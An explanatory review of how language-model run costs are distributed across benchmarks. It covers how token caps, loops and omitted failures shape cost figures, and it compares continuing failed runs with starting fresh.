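In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 tasks from advanced mathematics, each requiring a proof in Lean. A run could cost up to $200. The tasks differed sharply in difficulty. All nine models solved 129 of them, none solved 59, and some but not all solved the remaining 153. Luck explained little of this variation, since when the researchers ran two of the models three times on 72 tasks, each model got the same result every time on 69 of them.

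The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, and failures took 61.8% of that.

| Tasks solved by | Number of tasks | Total spending | Share of spending | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 59 | $29,921 | 24% | $56 |
| Exactly one model | 66 | $35,757 | 28% | $60 |
| Two to nine models | 216 | $59,928 | 48% | $31 |

Harder tasks clearly cost more, and some of the extra work was necessary. Among the tasks GPT-6 Astra solved, its proofs tended to be longer when fewer models could solve the task (rank correlation −0.84). But these figures don't establish two peaks in cost. Failed runs cost about $57 on average and successful runs about $28, but costs within each group could easily vary enough for the two groups to form a single peak. The averages also mix models with very different prices. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $12 per run, compared with an average of $41 across all nine models.

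The failures didn't cluster at the $200 cap either. Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used up their budget, and in the rest the model gave up. A $20 minimum may have mattered more than the cap. If a model reported failure before spending $20, the software normally rejected the report and told it to continue. This rule makes failures under $20 rarer and could itself create a cluster just above that amount.

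The rule forced 835 runs to continue, and 118 of them ended with a proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12 of its 13 such runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in none of its 134. Two models could therefore have similar clusters of expensive runs even if the extra spending helped only one of them.

Token counts can also rise with difficulty without leaving a gap. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 try to prove 12 problems from a university mathematics competition in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. By their estimates, the four easiest problems took about 25 million tokens each, the next four 100 million, and the two hardest that it solved 300 million. The two it failed took about 400 million each, only about a third more than the hardest it solved.

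### Runs that pile up at a limit

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured output tokens on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini used gradually more tokens as the questions got harder. Google's Gemini 3 models instead used a fairly steady number, about 20,000 for Gemini 3 Pro, and then jumped to a limit near 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash jumped at about the 150th question in the ranking and Gemini 3 Pro at about the 195th. Roughly 50 of Flash's runs and five of Pro's therefore ended near the limit, so Flash's token counts would have two distinct peaks.

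Du and colleagues think the jump probably reflects a cap on the context window. They also argue that a later jump is a sign of more efficient reasoning. The number of runs that reach the limit does reveal something about the model, but the figure of 64,000 doesn't. Nor does the spike show how many of those runs would have succeeded with more room. (The study's main results table lists an average of only 1,615 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash. Fifty runs of 64,000 tokens would by themselves bring the average to 16,000, so the two results must come from different settings.)

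The choice of questions probably makes the spike larger than it would be on an ordinary test. Du and colleagues kept questions of moderate difficulty, then selected those on which token use varied most between models. This favours questions on which some models produce very long runs. On the mathematics questions, Kimi K2.6 averaged 53,100 tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 87,900, against 6,700 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort. The distributions for Kimi and DeepSeek had long tails rather than second peaks.

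Runs can cluster below the official token limit. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a test of research-level mathematics, a run can use up to 1 million tokens, but once it passes 660,000, the model has to submit an answer in its next message. Runs that would otherwise have continued will therefore tend to end a little above 660,000, usually with an answer.

A limit on steps can have a similar effect. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tests compressed versions of the Polish language model Bielik on 67 tasks, each with a limit of 4 to 10 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, the median successful run took 3 steps and 3,504 tokens, while the median failed run took 8 steps and 12,298 tokens. The limit was 8 steps on 29 of the tasks, so many failed runs probably ended there. At 3-bit precision, the median failed run again took 8 steps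 but used 26,833 tokens, so a step limit doesn't determine where a peak in token counts falls.

A cap creates a peak only if enough runs reach it. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a limit of $50 per task affected at most 16.9% of runs for any of the five models tested. A tight cap can affect most runs, even on simple work. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 models the same prompt under two limits. At 1,500 tokens, eight reached the limit and produced invalid output, but at 8,000 all 11 finished with valid output. Readers often can't check whether a cap affected a result. McFadyen and colleagues found no documented token limit for 42 of the 61 published results they surveyed.

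### Errors at 8,000 to 10,000 characters

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One benchmark, HiToM, uses stories in which people move objects between containers and leave the room. The hardest questions ask what one person believes about another's beliefs, up to four levels deep. DeepSeek R1's correct answers on HiToM were mostly short, but its errors formed a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues call this a "bi-phasic" profile and conclude that long deliberation makes the reasoning collapse.

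The peak may instead come from the output limit, which the researchers set at 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it. English text has roughly four to five characters per token, so 2,048 tokens would be about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If the limit applied to R1, many of the errors in the peak could be unfinished answers.

Two other results have the same ambiguity. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its accuracy on HiToM from 48.1% to 70.6%. The early stop may have prevented bad reasoning, but it also left room for an answer before the token limit. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. If the limit included o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have cut off more answers.

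The limit probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gong and colleagues found real mistakes in the reasoning behind wrong answers, such as assuming that a character knew about a move made after he had left the room. Running the same questions with a much larger limit would help separate the two explanations. The collapse would be real if the long runs finished and were still wrong, but if most of them finished with the right answer, the limit would have caused the peak.

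### Loops and long tails

A run that repeats itself continues until something stops it. A token cap stops all such runs at the same token count, which adds to the upper peak. If there is no cap, they end at very different token counts and form a long tail.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overspent. Each retry of a failed action may cost only a few cents, but a loop of retries can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Because the catalogue includes only cases of overspending, it can't show how common overspending is.

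*When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares models paired with different agent software, reports token distributions with long tails. For one Qwen agent on software tasks, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total. Those runs averaged more than 90 times as many tokens as the rest, and nearly all of the agent's tokens went to failed attempts. The mean was higher than the median in 89 of the 90 combinations of model, software and benchmark with complete data. These figures show that token use is very uneven, but not that the distributions have a second peak.

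Agents can use many tokens on failed runs without looping. For all 27 models in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), failed runs made up a larger share of token use than of tasks. Failed runs had more rounds on average, and token use grew faster than the number of rounds, as expected when an agent re-reads its history.

### Short and long thinking

Some systems set a token budget before starting a task. *DOVA* (2026) describes a research system that allots about 1,000 tokens to classification, 4,000 to summarising, 16,000 to writing code, and 33,000 to research or complex reasoning. If half of its tasks were classification and half were research, and it used most of each budget, its token counts would cluster near 1,000 and 33,000. The higher cluster would result from the preset budget, and its runs might succeed as often as those in the lower cluster.

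A chart that combines runs with reasoning switched on and off can also have two peaks that have little to do with success. In Dai and Fan's counting experiment, reasoning made answers far longer without helping the typical model, so a chart of both modes would probably have two such peaks. Plotting each mode separately would show that the difference in length came from the reasoning setting.

### When the expensive runs are missing

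Researchers can also lose the upper peak by leaving out runs that never finished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives an example from a visual puzzle test. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. At medium effort, it answered 93 and scored 53%, with missing answers counted as wrong.

Counted the same way, o3 at high effort would have scored about 30%. If it had solved every missing puzzle, it would have scored 93%. The results therefore can't show whether high effort was better or worse than medium.

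The 37 puzzles were also not a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often right, wrong answers tended to use more tokens, and models with less compute were less likely to solve the missing puzzles. ARC Prize left the high-effort results off its leaderboard for this reason. In the worked example, leaving out the 30 runs that reached the first cap would raise the solve rate from 60% to 86% and cut the average token count from 38,800 to about 12,600.

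### The cost of a success and the cost of trying

An average can mislead even when no runs are missing. In the worked example, runs under the first cap use an average of 38,800 tokens, but 90 of the 100 runs use either 8,000 or 100,000. The number of tokens used in a successful run is also very different from the number used to get a success, which includes the failed runs along the way.

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for a service that completes Lean proofs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The service proved 94.2% of 2,012 benchmark entries, restarting from its saved work when a run failed. The run that produced the accepted proof cost a median of $0.056. The mean cost per entry, including all failed runs and unsolved entries, was $0.153.

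The second figure is 2.7 times the first, but failures explain only part of the difference, because one figure is a median and the other is a mean. Successful proof runs accounted for 58% of the $307 total, so their mean cost was about $0.094. A minority of expensive successes accounts for the increase from $0.056 to $0.094. The rest of the difference comes from earlier failed runs and from entries the service never proved.

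Ganguly and colleagues found that the mean full cost per proved entry was 1.1 times the mean cost of the proof run on VERINA (a test of program verification), 1.4 times on PutnamBench (a set of university competition problems), and 5.3 times on olympiad problems. The 116 unsolved entries accounted for 27% of the total cost, or about $0.72 each, compared with $0.12 for each proved entry. The service had no fixed budget per problem, so there was no common limit around which the costs of failures could cluster. The costs of successful proofs also had a long tail, with the 99th percentile on PutnamBench at 18 times the median.

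Comparing models by cost per task attempted can give a very different result from comparing them by cost per task solved. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Hunyuan hy4 cost about $3.70 per task attempted and $19 per task solved, while GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 and $838. Astra was about 107 times as expensive per task attempted but only 44 times as expensive per task solved, because it failed less often.

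## Whether more tokens or a fresh start would rescue a failed run

After a run fails, a model can use more tokens to continue it or to start again. The long run was building towards an answer if continuing it finds solutions that a fresh start would not have found with the same total number of tokens. Otherwise, the solution didn't depend on that particular run. The closest study of this question found that long runs usually saved tokens but almost never reached answers that a fresh start couldn't. The study covers only two small models, and in larger systems the better choice depends on the problem.

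### Cutting a run and continuing it

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from MATH, giving 178 cases of one model on one problem. In each case, the model first made one run of up to 16,384 tokens. Bulut then cut that run at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and had the model continue four times from each cut, with up to 1,024 more tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer.

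In such an experiment, the solve rate often jumps from one cut to the next. A jump can occur just because the remaining work now fits the token allowance, even though it looks like a moment of insight. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to work through a problem and each continuation is allowed 1,024. Continuations from a cut at 1,000 tokens will run out before finishing, but most from a cut at 2,000 will succeed. Several of Ministral's apparent breakthroughs arose this way. When Bulut raised the allowance to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of the run.

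Bulut therefore also had the models solve each problem from scratch with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, making four attempts at each budget. The advantage of continuing is

$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat{p}(t; B) - \hat{R}(t + B)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens before the cut and $B$ is the 1,024 tokens allowed after it. The share of continuations that succeed is $\hat{p}$, and $\hat{R}$ is the share of fresh runs that succeed with the same total, estimated from the nearest budgets tested. Suppose three of four continuations succeed after a cut at 2,048 tokens, and fresh runs of 3,072 tokens succeed a quarter of the time. The advantage is then 0.5.

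### One indispensable beginning in 178

Bulut called the beginning of a run indispensable if continuing from it succeeded at least 75% of the time, with an advantage of at least 0.5, and fresh runs of 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 cases qualified, a Gemma run cut at 896 tokens with an advantage of 0.75. In two other cases the advantage was large enough, but a fresh run of 4,096 tokens also solved the problem.

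The figure of 178 makes such cases look rarer than they are. In 43 cases, the model could already solve the problem from the first 16 tokens of its run, so a longer beginning had little to add. In another 84, neither continuing nor a fresh run of 4,096 tokens solved the problem reliably. That leaves 51 cases in which a long beginning could realistically have mattered. One in 51 is still a small share and strong evidence against the idea that long runs often contain a sudden insight that the model couldn't easily find again.

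### What the earlier tokens saved

The early part of a run can help the model even when it isn't essential. In 13 of Ministral's cases, the model could finish reliably only from the last cut, when much of the work was done. Bulut had measured fresh runs at exactly comparable budgets for nine of these, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. In the other four, a matching restart would have needed 9,216 tokens, more than the largest budget tested. Compared with restarts of 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two cases and tied in two.

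With 8,192 tokens, fresh runs succeeded at least 75% of the time in 11 of the 13 cases, and in nine they matched the success rate of continued runs. Bulut concludes that the earlier reasoning mostly worked as compression, letting the model reach the same success rate with fewer tokens.

But a run could be among these 13 cases only if at least six of eight continuations from its last cut had succeeded, so continuing started with a success rate of 75% or more. The nine wins show that a run already close to an answer is worth finishing, but not whether to continue one that has gone wrong. The experiment by Feng, Kempe and colleagues is better evidence on that question, because models in it recovered more often after the researchers deleted an abandoned branch.

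The comparison is also stricter than the choice people face in practice. If an unfinished run has used 4,000 tokens and only 1,000 more are available, the alternative to continuing is a fresh run of 1,000 tokens, not 5,000. Bulut's method counts the earlier tokens as part of the continuation because it measures whether they were worth using. A run can therefore fail that test even when continuing it would take fewer additional tokens than starting over.

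### Compute-limited and capability-limited failure

The fresh runs also show whether each model's failure is compute-limited, meaning it disappears when the model has more tokens, or capability-limited, meaning it remains at every budget tested.

Among problems that a model couldn't solve almost at once, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma solved between 10% and 12% at every token budget. Most of Ministral's failures were therefore compute-limited, while most of Gemma's were capability-limited. Removing the easiest problems partly explains why Ministral started at zero, but it can't explain the climb to 79%.

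The labels apply only to the token budgets tested, and Gemma might solve more of these problems with 100,000 tokens. Each label also applies only to a particular model on a particular problem, since the two models fell into the same broad category on only 42 of the 89 problems.

On 18 of 40 problems, Gemma's solve rate fell at least once as the budget grew, and on five of those it fell by half or more. Bulut compares this with overthinking. But with only four attempts per budget, chance could produce many such drops. If a model's true solve rate is 50% at two budgets, the second set of four attempts will have at least two fewer successes than the first about one time in seven.

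Many failures at a token cap are compute-limited, as in Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same questions, with reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens. The 37% of runs that finished were right 99.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for those cut off. The finished runs probably had easier questions, so the gap overstates the damage from the cap. But reasoning caught up with the accuracy of the model's direct answers once the cap reached 2,048 tokens, so most of the failures disappeared with more room.

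Some cut-off runs need only enough extra tokens to state an answer. Nie and colleagues gave unfinished reasoning back to the same model with reasoning switched off and asked it to answer. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points with a reasoning cap of 2,048 tokens, and by 2.2 points with a cap of 4,096, when fewer runs were unfinished.

A higher token limit doesn't help a run that is stuck in a loop. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found loops in many of the programming runs that exceeded a limit of 32,000 tokens. Ending the reasoning early and leaving the remaining tokens for the answer raised the success rate of one model, CodeReason-7B, by almost 20 percentage points. No single stopping point worked for every model.

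Continuing an unfinished run also differs from reopening a finished one. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), whenever one of three small models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning finished early, the software removed the ending and prompted it to continue. Accuracy was lower than in normal runs in almost every test. In one example, the model had already reached the correct answer, then reworked parts it had settled and changed to a wrong one. The "Wait" experiments by Ghosal and colleagues also reopened finished runs.

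### Whether the first tokens reveal a failure

If a model's early tokens showed that a run would fail, the system could restart the run before it used many tokens. Several studies report that a simple classifier can predict success from a model's internal activity early in a run. Bulut argues that such classifiers may be detecting which problems are hard rather than which runs are going badly.

The usual measure for these classifiers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct run a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong run, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

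Some of these pairs come from the same problem and others from two different problems, so the pooled score splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both runs are on the same problem. Only the within-problem part measures whether the classifier can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

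Suppose a model makes ten runs on each of two problems, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A classifier gives every run on the easy problem the same high score and every run on the hard problem the same low score. There are 10 correct runs and 10 wrong ones, which make 100 pairs. In 18 of the pairs, both runs are on the same problem and have the same score, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. In 81 of the other 82, the correct run is on the easy problem and the classifier ranks it higher. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the classifier can't tell correct runs from wrong ones on the same problem.

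If a study has only one run per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a very high pooled score can't show that the classifier has learned anything about the attempt itself. Bulut found that problem difficulty alone can produce scores as high as the published ones, which range from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek R1 runs by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. This score used nothing from the run itself, and its AUROC was 0.873.

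Bulut then rebuilt an early-prediction experiment using a public collection of 256 runs on each of 128 MATH problems by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. A classifier that used the model's internal state at the fourth token had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that Joey David reported in 2025 for a similar setup. Bulut also tested whether the same classifier could tell correct runs from wrong ones on the same problem, using all 256 runs on each of the 22 problems with enough of both. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance, and it did no better at any of the other nine points tested, up to 512 tokens.

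A classifier trained to compare runs on the same problem did only slightly better, with a best average of 0.556. On three of the 22 problems, however, separate classifiers could distinguish failures from successes by the fourth token, with scores between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of those problems, the failures were four to six times shorter than the successes. On one, the median failure had 2,364 characters and the median success had 15,321. The model had apparently answered without reasoning in the failed runs. A rule that abandoned long runs would have discarded the successful runs on these problems and kept the failed ones.

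These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On problems the model usually failed, the early tokens did not predict failure. Bulut also ran a test on the two small models, with the rules fixed in advance. The difficulty label, the topic, simple features of the problem's text and the model's name predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test included only 33 runs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

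Other signals may still work. Chen, Peng and colleagues calculated a deep-thinking ratio from the first 50 tokens, and using it to choose among runs on the same problem usually helped. But a high pooled AUROC isn't enough reason to abandon a run early.

Bulut's study has limits. Both small models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, each case had only one original run, and every continuation and restart was on mathematics. The classifier results come from a third small model, also on mathematics. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison between continuing and restarting on a leading model at equal token counts.

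### Longer and repeated attempts on Erdős problems

The nearest evidence from larger models concerns proofs, which a computer can check. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple program that keeps a model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. The model edits a proof file, gets an error report after each edit, and eventually submits the file. If the checker rejects it, the program condenses the history into a short summary, and the model continues with the same file and a mostly empty context.

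A long h1 attempt is therefore partly a continuation and partly a restart, and the balance between them affects how many problems the model solves. On 100 university competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when the program wrote a summary after every turn, 72 when it allowed ten turns between summaries, and 60 when it allowed 200. Summarising too often seems to discard useful context, while waiting too long leaves the model with a history that no longer helps it.

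The researchers compared longer attempts with repeated ones on six problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, running Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each. On five of the problems, the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) reached 82.5% at an average cost of $121. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, works in a similar way and uses the same model. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) was 75.4% at $191.

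Both costs cover only searches that ended in a proof. If one of three parallel attempts succeeds, the cost includes what the other two had spent by then, but if all three fail, their spending is left out. Moalla and colleagues followed this convention because the published results for AlphaProof Nexus don't include the cost of complete failures.

They give an invented example of how misleading this can be. An attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. The last row of the table adds the cost of failures.

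| | One attempt | Two attempts in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof | 90% | 99% |
| Average cost of a successful search | $12 | $8 |
| Average cost of all searches | $20.80 | $9.92 |

Leaving out failures makes a single attempt appear to use much less computation than it does. It hides less of the computation used by two attempts, because they rarely both fail. In this example, making two attempts is better because most proofs come quickly, and a quick success in one attempt stops a long search in the other.

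In the Erdős results, by contrast, pass@1 within h1 reached 82.5% at $138 with failures included, while pass@3 cost $202 to do at least as well. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. The best choice also varied by problem. On Erdős problem 152, ten parallel attempts were the best option at $483, with a success rate of 87.5%, but six longer attempts reached 94.2% at $535.

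These percentages are much higher than a model would achieve on a typical unsolved problem, because the comparison includes only problems that all three systems had solved at least once. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a $300 budget for each of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none.

All 16 attempts at the sixth problem, Erdős 125, ended when Lean ran out of time. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which adds a specialised prover, solved it in half its attempts. A longer attempt or a fresh start would probably have hit the same timeouts in h1, so the sensible response was to change the software.

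h1 running Claude Opus 4.7 failed to prove another theorem, a result in group theory, in 11 attempts that took 255 hours and cost $6,000. MerLean, a system that divides a proof into smaller statements, proved it with the same model in just over three hours. h1 also proved it after the researchers switched to GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit on what a system can prove can therefore depend on both the model and the software around it.

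### A ceiling that belonged to GPT-5

If failures were only bad luck, enough fresh starts would solve every problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested this with 32 runs of GPT-5 at medium effort on 290 problems from the three easier tiers of FrontierMath.

| Runs per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
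| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50%. If GPT-5 had been 29% likely to solve every problem, four runs would have solved about 75% of them at least once. They solved 39%, so the model must have solved some problems fairly reliably and others almost never. None of the runs used up its token budget, so a token cap didn't cause the failures.

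Epoch AI also chose ten problems that neither GPT-5 nor any other model it had tried had solved, and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them, though it may still have had a small chance. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem in about 1 in 1,000 runs. It would take roughly 700 runs to have an even chance of at least one success, which would be too expensive to be practical.

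Later models exceeded that ceiling. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch AI measured Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the same three tiers in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the harder fourth tier. Language models could therefore solve most of the problems that GPT-5 had failed.

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the ceiling. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of them. If the answer key was wrong for a third of the original problems, even a perfect model would have levelled off near 67%. The old and new scores therefore aren't directly comparable, and some of GPT-5's apparent failures may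 have been correct answers.

Fresh starts can also lose partial progress. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes 11 independent runs on a Tier 4 problem he wrote. Each used at least 100,000 reasoning tokens, and only one was correct. The official solution has seven steps. The ten failed runs scored an average of 2.2 out of 7, and the best of them scored 4.5. Together they fully worked out four steps and found parts of the other three, so combining them would have helped but would not have completed the solution.

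### Choosing what to do next

The right response to a failed run depends on how it ended. A run that was still making progress when it reached its token cap is worth continuing, or the model can be forced to answer if the work looks nearly complete. A run that was looping needs a fresh start, and one that failed because of a timeout or a broken tool needs a software fix. If the model finished and gave a wrong answer, telling it to keep thinking probably won't help. It needs either new information, such as a failed test, or a new attempt.

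If many runs are failing, a small restart curve can show which kind of failure is most common. Bulut suggests four budgets. A practical version uses 10 to 20 typical problems with checkable answers and four fresh runs per problem at each budget, with each budget double the last. Budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens would use at most about 61,000 tokens per problem. For a coding agent, the lowest budget should be close to what a successful run normally uses.

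| Solve rate as the budget grows | Likely reason for failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Too few tokens | Raise the cap, and continue unfinished runs |
| Stays at a middling level on each problem | Chance differences between runs | Make several fresh runs, then check the answers or take a vote |
| Stays close to zero | Lack of capability, a faulty problem or unsuitable tools | Check the problem and the tools, then change the method or the model |
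| Rises and then falls | Extra reasoning that does harm | Set the cap near the peak |

The second and third rows require looking at individual problems, because an average of 50% could mean that the model solves every problem half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Fresh starts help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. Four attempts are too few to be sure about any one problem, so borderline ones need more. Bulut doubled the number of attempts to eight at 148 uncertain points, and at 55 of them the model still succeeded between three and five times.

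When the curve is rising and a run is unfinished, continuing usually takes fewer tokens than starting again, because a fresh run has to repeat the earlier work. An agent may save less by continuing, because it re-reads a long history at every further step. Starting again with the current files and a short summary, as h1 does, keeps much of the progress and uses fewer tokens per step. If it isn't clear whether the run is on the right track, one option is to split the remaining budget between continuing it and one fresh attempt, and to stop both when either passes the check.
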